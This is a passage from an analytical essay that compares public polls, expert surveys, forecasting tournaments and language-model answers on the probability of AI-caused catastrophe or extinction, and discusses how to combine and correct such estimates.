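The experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. People tend to underestimate the total probability of an outcome with so many possible causes, and faulty infrastructure software is harder to picture than a hostile robot. The public may also expect AI to improve more slowly, which would lower its estimate without any error in reasoning about risk.

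Forecasts of this event can eventually be checked, unlike forecasts of extinction. Both specialist groups think that, if the event happens at all, there is a one in four chance it happens by 2031 and an even chance it happens by 2035. The median expert estimate of 62% therefore implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035. A single outcome can't settle whether the public's 35% or the experts' 62% was the better forecast, but an early disaster would be evidence against the public's figure.

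The panel also considered a global catastrophe caused by AI. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
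| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

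The institute's highlights give the public's forecast only for the smaller event, an accident with 50 deaths. A low estimate for that event does not imply a low estimate for a catastrophe. In the institute's 2022 survey, the public gave a higher estimate of extinction risk than the superforecasters did.

The fivefold difference between the two scenarios also shows how much a forecast of catastrophe depends on a forecast of technology. Two people could agree about how dangerous a very capable AI would be and still give very different estimates because they disagree about when it will exist. Researchers who ask only for the final probability can't distinguish a mistake about danger from a disagreement about timing.

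### What the polls measure

Most opinion polls don't ask for a probability. In 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023), and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives the results for late 2024.

Other pollsters have asked different questions. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the main results of a survey of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival".

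| Date | Pollster | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | YouGov, in MarketingProfs | The same | 36% |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Public First, in The Blaze | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
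| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 27% and 73% in the table come from differently worded questions, so the difference between them can't be read as a rise over four months. A voter who thinks AI probably won't destroy humanity could truthfully call it a moderate risk, and could certainly be somewhat concerned that it "could potentially" do so. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% of Americans were concerned that any technology would end the human race. Since AI is a technology, the much higher figure for AI alone must reflect different wording, a change in opinion, or both.

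The Politico poll comes closest to asking about likelihood. In it, 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. According to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian report on the poll, 15% thought the risk very small, 7% saw none and 15% didn't know. But "moderate risk" can't be converted into a number, because it might mean 30% to one respondent and 1% to another.

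Jain's survey separates belief from priority more clearly than any of the others. Although 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. Only about 2% both thought extinction was likely and named AI, so most of the voters who prioritised AI probably had other reasons, such as jobs.

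People also rank AI below older dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens picked up to three likely causes of human extinction; 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, found a similar order in Britain. According to the summary by their employer, Rethink Priorities, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and 37% pandemics, with AI substantially lower. Ord's order is almost the reverse, so by his standard the public puts the wrong dangers at the top. This criticism is separate from the claim that the public's estimate of total risk is too low.

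### Warnings, headlines and a lecture

The polls of September 2026 followed a burst of warnings about AI, and the danger was already in the headlines when Public First began its poll. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how "P(doom)", a term for the probability of an AI disaster, suddenly became mainstream after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown in AI development.

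People tend to judge a danger as more likely when it comes easily to mind, so we would expect more concern after such warnings. Hubinger's 10% estimate also gave people a number to anchor on, which they had lacked before. Pollsters tend to ask about a danger when it is in the news, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* did after the same warnings, so their results probably overstate how worried people usually are.

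The warnings may not explain everything, though. In early June, more than a quarter of voters already thought extinction from AI was likely. And 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March. If the warnings had made people more negative about AI in general, that figure should have risen too.

Politics also seems to matter. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If easier recall were the only cause, concern should have risen in both groups, unless conservatives saw much less of the news. The size of the divide also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 9 points compared with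 YouGov's 17 in 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that views did not closely follow party.

Experiments give better evidence about the effects of information, because researchers decide who sees it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe, but people stayed more concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. At least within the subject of AI, these experiments found no evidence for Harford's worry that talk of AI disaster distracts people from other dangers.

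A longer and more persuasive presentation raised estimates modestly. In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and matched both sets of answers for 89 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

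Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate after an hour of argument and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Confidence also rose, most of all among the newcomers.

The audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey had no comparison group and no follow-up to check whether the change lasted. Its lowest answer option was "under 5%", which the researchers counted as 2.5%, so an estimate of one in 15 million would have entered the average as 1 in 40.

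Estimates rose after people read a vivid account, which is consistent with their having underestimated the risk because they had never pictured it. But a vivid account would also raise the estimates of people who had the risk about right, so neither the Zurich experiments nor the Harvard survey shows whether the estimates became more or less accurate.

### What the public underestimates, and compared with whom

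For a serious accident or attack involving AI, the public's estimate is well below those of both experts and superforecasters. For extinction, answers in percentages give little support to premise 2. The public's estimate was slightly below that of the domain experts and well above that of the superforecasters, so whether the public underestimates the risk depends on which specialists a government trusts. The "1 in X" answers are far below both groups' estimates, but probably few respondents meant them as probabilities.

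People tend to keep their guesses within a narrow range, which could account for much of the pattern in the percentage answers. The public's 35% estimate for a serious AI event is seven times its 5% estimate for extinction. The ratio is about ten for domain experts and 70 for superforecasters. Lichtenstein and colleagues found the same narrow range in guesses about causes of death. The comparison of ratios is rough because the estimates come from different samples, four years apart, and the extinction estimates cover any cause while the others cover only AI. If it holds, the public's percentages will tend to be too low for likely disasters and too high for very unlikely ones. The argument for setting them aside would then be wrong about the direction of the error for some of the risks most central to it.

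This makes it hard for a government to correct public estimates by a fixed factor. Asking the question differently changed the estimate by a factor of 750,000, far more than a correction by a factor of five in either direction. Officials would first have to choose one way of asking and test it on rare events whose frequencies are known, such as deaths by lightning. Karger and his colleagues have begun such experiments, and early results suggest that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. Until there is a tested method, a median from a public survey is weak evidence of what people believe about extinction, and even weaker evidence that they underestimate the risk.

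## How expert estimates are made, and how far they can be checked

Premise 3 is that experts err less than the public about unprecedented risks. To test this fairly, researchers would ask experts and other people the same questions, give everyone a reason to try hard, and wait for the outcomes. The closest to such a test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The outcomes of some of its shorter-range questions are now known.

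### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two figures. Two analysts decided who counted as an expert from applicants' publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The 172 questions ranged from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to human extinction by 2100.

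Participants made forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the two groups into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The organisers could pay for accuracy on the short-range questions because those would have answers within a few years. They couldn't do that for the extinction questions, so they offered bonuses for writing explanations that other participants found persuasive and for predicting what other participants would say.

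The domain experts' final medians were higher than the superforecasters', at 6% against 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% against 0.38% for extinction caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but it measured the gap in percentage points, which makes any disagreement about a tiny risk look small. The median nuclear expert put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the median superforecaster's 0.074%. The ratio for AI was almost the same, at 7.9.

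Nuclear experts and AI experts know about quite different things, but both groups gave estimates seven or eight times higher than the superforecasters did. Individual participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI can't explain a high estimate for nuclear war, so some of the gap probably comes from a general outlook on how fragile the world is.

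The medians also don't show most of the disagreement. Among superforecasters and domain experts combined, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI ran from about 1 in a million to 37%, a roughly 400,000-fold difference, even after excluding seven people who answered zero. A government that decided to follow expert opinion could therefore find a qualified person to support almost any number.

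The tournament's published results have narrow confidence intervals, with upper ends only two to five times their lower ends. These intervals show how precisely the tournament measured the median answer. They would be narrow even if every participant were badly wrong, as long as enough of them gave similar answers near the middle.

The tournament also did not produce an agreed ranking of the dangers. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord thought an engineered pandemic was about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, but that hardly explains a reversal this large.

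### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months, the two groups were about as far apart as when they began. Karger and colleagues point out that this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners. If two intelligent people have read the same evidence and still disagree, each has some reason to think they are wrong, and both should move toward the other's view. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never be embarrassed by the result.

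Their evidence is that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high everyone else's long-range forecasts would be. The first finding can be read innocently. Most arguments for extinction from AI concern systems far more capable than those of 2022, so a person could sincerely expect nothing unusual by 2024 and a disaster by 2070. The second finding is harder to explain away, though it shows a mistake about colleagues' views, not necessarily about AI.

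Several participants described more mundane obstacles in the discussion below the institute's announcement. During the forecasting exercise, they had argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled that a single pandemic forecast took about 90 minutes and that replies often took more than a week, by which point he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls to go through the assumptions. A third thought that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

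Given these accounts, better-organised discussion might still bring experts closer together. The lack of convergence is also weak evidence about the quality of either side's arguments, because many participants may never have properly heard them.

### Who volunteers to forecast the end of the world

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many concluded years ago that preventing extinction was among the best options. People who think the risk of extinction is negligible have little reason to join the movement on those grounds, or to spend months in a tournament about that risk.

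This selection probably raised the experts' median, but it can't be the only reason the median was high. Ord is a founder of the movement, and the experts' estimate for extinction from nuclear war was still 5.5 times his estimate for existential catastrophe from the same cause.

About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If those rates apply to the starting numbers, roughly 40 experts and 70 superforecasters remained. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, since forecasting for months is unusual for a busy academic but a normal hobby for a superforecaster. He proposed recruiting professors and doctoral students from unrelated fields as a comparison group, to separate the effect of knowing about the risks from the temperament of people who sign up to discuss them.

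Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on questions that mostly resolve within two years, and on such questions a forecast that things will stay as they are is usually correct. The habit of making that forecast could lead them to underestimate a danger that grows with a new technology. Some other forecasting sources with strong records, including the group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, have published higher estimates of the risk from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.

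The background material and the answer format may also have affected the estimates. The material included earlier published estimates, which participants could use as anchors. Participants answered in percentages, and nobody has tried the "1 in X" format on them. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the format's effect on the public had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect among experts, because they had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities.

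That is plausible, but a weaker effect could still be large. If the experts' estimate for AI fell by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. Testing this would be cheap, and until someone does, it is unfair to treat the public's answers as an artefact of the question and the experts' answers as considered beliefs.

### Asking thousands of AI researchers

A larger sample should depend less on who enjoys forecasting tournaments. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, which became one of the most quoted numbers in the debate. Grace and Sandkühler, who led the survey's analysis, report that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10%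 or more, depending on how the question was worded.

The group repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

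The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion. As with the public surveys, a few changed answers can move a median a long way, and people who answer in round numbers rarely choose a value between 5% and 10%. The mean, which rose modestly, is a better measure of that change.

A round estimate of 10% may also be less informative than it seems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A researcher using it that way means something like "I can't rule this out, and it worries me". An engineer who gave a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing would be expressing a very different state of knowledge.

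Another pair of answers shows how unsettled the researchers' beliefs are. They gave a median date of 2042 for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for an even chance that every occupation could be automated. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second should take another 56 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. The problem that makes public surveys hard to interpret evidently affects surveys of AI experts too.

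The results may also depend on who replied. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in 2024 and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. About 760 respondents, under 4% of those invited, gave an estimate of at least 10%. The low response rate doesn't matter if the researchers who didn't reply think much the same as those who did, but the survey can't show whether they do.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of them took existential risk as their starting point. If other sceptics declined too, the survey's risk estimates are too high. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies now publish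 less in the places AI Impacts recruits from, but nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, thinks critics have underrated the survey's robustness, perhaps partly because the group described its methods too briefly in 2022.

When a survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% mentioned existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that respondents mostly worried about who uses today's systems and how, although a group larger than the 3% raised the control of future advanced AI. These results don't contradict surveys that ask for the probability of extinction, because a person can put that probability at 5% and still spend more time worrying about fraud.

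Smaller polls from the autumn of 2026 also found the profession divided. The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, but Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good.

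The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at the same university in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. A survey that reports only a median leaves out everyone who declines to give a number, and their judgment that nobody knows enough may be the one a government most needs to hear.

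People whose job is to prevent the disaster are at the other extreme. In February 2026, organisers surveyed the people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, and published the answers of 59 who agreed. No one gave less than 5%. Some readers objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had circulated essays by some of the group's most prominent members, which some attendees read before answering.

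| Group | Question | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | About 1 in a million to 37% (middle 90%, with domain experts) |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | As above |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date given | 5% | 0% to 70% (middle 90%) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% | A quarter gave 25% or more |
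| Existential-risk and AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 14% to 50% (middle half) |

The medians are higher in groups whose work deals more closely with the risk. People who study the risk may learn that it is serious, or people who already think it is serious may choose to study it. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. To see how much training changes people's minds, researchers could ask students for their estimates before they choose a speciality and again several years later. The questions also differed between groups. Three of the five were asked about disempowerment as well as extinction, which must raise their answers somewhat.

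### When panels disagree about smaller disasters

Extinction is an unusually hard case, so it helps to check whether experts agree about nearer and smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI using the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, at 10% or more within five years if present trends continued.

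If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. In the same few months, the experts on the LEAP panel were asked about an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Their forecasts imply only about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

The risks in the Delphi study overlap, and some, such as inequality, would build up slowly rather than occur as a single event, which narrows the gap between the two panels. But for the panels to agree, nearly all 18 risks would have to occur together or not at all. More likely, people asked about 24 dangers one at a time give each a plausible-looking probability without checking what those probabilities imply together. Members of the public would probably do the same.

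### The opinion of 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models from 33 developers. Large language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers to the same question in 2023 varied five times as much.

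The 241 models learned from much the same text, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. Kauk concludes that their answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, further shaped by the companies' training, and are unlikely to be independent judgments. If so, their close agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had worked separately.

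Two results fit this explanation less well. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. And when models reasoned for longer, their best estimate barely changed but their upper limit rose. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still estimate 10%. Unless they do, a government shouldn't count the models' estimates as additional evidence, since it would be counting the human surveys twice.

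The models also show why agreement among human experts would be weak evidence of accuracy. Specialists read the same few books and argue with the same colleagues. If everyone in the tournament had ended at 3%, it would still have been hard to tell whether they had found the right answer or had given in because they were tired of arguing.

### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on the 38 tournament questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance.

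The tie combines two opposite results. On AI, both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and the domain experts 8.6%. Three other questions were about AI scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

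| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts. After the olympiad result alone, someone who began by trusting the two groups equally should trust the experts' view of AI progress 3.7 times as much as the other group's. All four results happened because the same language models improved faster than expected, so their combined weight is probably close to that of a single result. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, would be valid only if the results were independent.

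Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

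In all of these cases the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. They were right about AI and wrong about hydrogen. The simpler explanation is that specialists tend to believe in the technology they work on, so their forecasts look good whenever it takes off. But AI experts may have had real insight into their field while climate experts did not have it into theirs.

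AI has moved even faster since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including those he made as a member of the LEAP panel. In 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

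The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, though formal validation of the result could take several years. The same researchers gave the median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment that is now in circulation, and they gave it while expecting AI to advance far more slowly than it has.

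Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts did better, and that the heads of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Governments can hardly treat company heads as neutral judges of products they are selling, but on the narrow question of how fast AI would progress, they deserved more credit than most forecasters gave them.

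Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters have so far underestimated how capable AI would become but predicted its effects on the world reasonably well. Extinction estimates depend partly on each, so being right about the speed of AI progress does not by itself show good judgment about its dangers.

### Why nobody can check a forecast of 1%

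Suppose a superforecaster says there is a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, an expert says 6%, and humanity survives. The superforecaster gave survival a 99% chance and the expert gave it 94%, so the outcome favours the superforecaster by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.94, or about 1.05. After waiting 78 years, someone who had trusted both equally would be 51.3% confident in the lower forecast and 48.7% confident in the higher one. Extinction would favour the expert by six to one, but nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

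Forecasters normally avoid this problem by making many forecasts. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three of them should happen. The chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none would be good evidence that the forecaster's 1% is too high. For a single danger observed over successive periods of 78 years, 300 trials would take more than 23,000 years, and the danger would have to stay the same throughout. Testing the public's answer in the "1 in X" format, which was 1 in 15 million, would take about 45 million trials.

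A forecaster could instead build up a record on other rare events, such as bank failures and dam collapses, where three hundred cases is feasible. But the record would show skill with banks and dams, for which there are base rates to look up. Extending it to engineered pandemics would require a further argument, based on something other than the record itself.

This obstacle applies equally to experts, superforecasters and the public, so it is no reason to think the experts' estimates are worse than anyone else's. But it means premise 3 can't rest on a track record of predicting the events it is about.

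### Substitutes for an outcome

In 2022, Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, proposed using the judgments of other good forecasters to reward good forecasts when outcomes can't be used. In their method, called reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median answer, paying more for closer predictions.

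The idea is that someone who expects the other group to be competent and honest will do best by working out the truth, since the other group should reach the same answer. The organisers can pay within days instead of waiting until 2100. The three researchers also wanted to use this approach for other judgements that are hard to score, such as which explanations are insightful, which short-range questions would be most informative about long-range danger, and which policies would reduce that danger.

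Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers does not correct a mistake they all share. If the true risk is 5% but everyone expects everyone else to say 1%, they will all write 1% and collect the full reward. People who are good at predicting others' answers tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but no one knows whether this holds over decades.

In the tournament, participants who best predicted the views of others gave lower estimates for every source of catastrophe and extinction. This is weak evidence for low estimates, because most people's estimates were low and people commonly assume that others think as they do. A participant with a typical opinion would therefore predict the group well without knowing anything special about the risk.

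These substitutes are also easy to misreport. In the LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first published as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the difference. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid.

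A second kind of substitute is an early indicator, a near-term event that one side expects and the other doesn't. If people who fear AI predicted some development by 2030 and sceptics predicted its absence, the result would be evidence for one side decades before 2100. The search for such events in the tournament mostly failed, because the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. They disagreed about what would happen after the next few years, so ordinary events will tend not to change either side's view.

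One of a few exceptions is the question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Even here, a "yes" would mostly settle how fast AI has developed.

### What experts have been shown to know

Premise 3 has support on short-range questions. The institute collected forecasts from educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. A typical member of the public would rank about 97th among 100 participants. The comparison isn't quite fair. Participants had months, teammates and prizes, while the public answered a survey, so some of the gap reflects effort. A government seeking forecasts for the next three years would still be right to prefer either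 specialist group to the public.

Even so, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

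This short-range skill is a reason to follow experts on extinction only if it carries over to long-range forecasts. The institute looked for evidence of this by comparing each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view about extinction that a government could adopt. The institute could have missed a modest relationship because there were so few questions over so short a period. The questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a better test.

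Expert judgment therefore deserves more trust on some parts of the problem than on others. AI specialists predicted AI progress better than generalists did, though not well. Specialists can also say what a disaster would require and which steps are physically possible, and much of that can be checked before any disaster happens, as astronomers check the orbits of asteroids. But estimating the probability of extinction also requires judging how governments, companies and survivors would behave in a situation nobody has seen. No record shows that domain experts do this better than superforecasters, or that either group does it better than the public.

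## Combining expert and public estimates

Even if no source has proven reliable, a government can combine several flawed estimates, as medical researchers do when every trial of a treatment has flaws. The weight each estimate deserves depends on what its flaws are.

### Bias, random error and weight

Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, describe the result of a medical study as a sum:

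reported estimate = truth + bias + random error

Averaging more answers reduces random error but not bias. Bias can come from a flaw in a study, such as a confusing answer format. It can also come from a mismatch between the study's question and the government's, as when a survey asks about disempowerment as well as extinction but the government wants to know only about extinction.

For small probabilities, the sum works best with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, 50% is 0, 5% is −2.9, 1 in 1,000 is −6.9 and 1 in 15 million is −16.5. Dividing the odds by five always lowers the log-odds by 1.6, so one number can describe the bias of people who understate every risk fivefold, which a fixed number of percentage points could not do.

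The "truth" in this sum is the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign given all the evidence now available. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) avoids this debatable idea by comparing each forecast with the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a method that works for elections but not for extinction.

*Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing any bias before combining forecasts. If researchers know the size of the bias, they can subtract it. For a public that understates the odds of every risk fivefold, subtracting the bias of −1.6 from the log-odds multiplies the odds by five, and the corrected estimate is as good as one that never had the bias. Villner and Bottai give a medical example in which O'Rourke and colleagues had separate evidence that the median observational study overestimated a treatment's effect by 30%,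 so they adjusted the results and kept the studies.

Researchers usually don't know the exact size of a bias. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, explain that they should then shift the estimate by their best guess and also widen the range around it. The wider range reduces the estimate's weight in the combined result, which is proportional to

1/(σ² + τ²)

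where σ² is the variance of the random error and τ² is the variance of the bias, a measure of how unsure researchers are about its size. If σ² + τ² is 1 for one source and 4 for another, the less certain source gets a fifth of the total weight. It gets no weight at all only if τ² is infinite.

Turner and colleagues tested a way of adjusting for bias on studies of an injection given to some pregnant women to protect their later babies from a blood disease. British appraisers had found 11 relevant studies but based their main conclusions on the two they considered most relevant. Turner and colleagues object that such a cut-off is arbitrary and can discard valuable evidence. They asked assessors to judge the likely direction and size of each study's biases, then adjusted the results. This moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance.

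A government that ignores the public's estimates is using this kind of cut-off. But the medical method needs someone to judge the biases, and Villner and Bottai warn that any mistakes by the assessors will carry over into the result. If the experts who gave the competing estimates also assessed the public's bias, their own errors would enter the calculation twice.

### What a larger survey can't fix

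The survey of 912 American graduates shows how large τ² could be. When the institute changed the answer format and added examples, their median estimate fell by 13.6 log-odds units for extinction and by 13.3 for extinction caused by AI.

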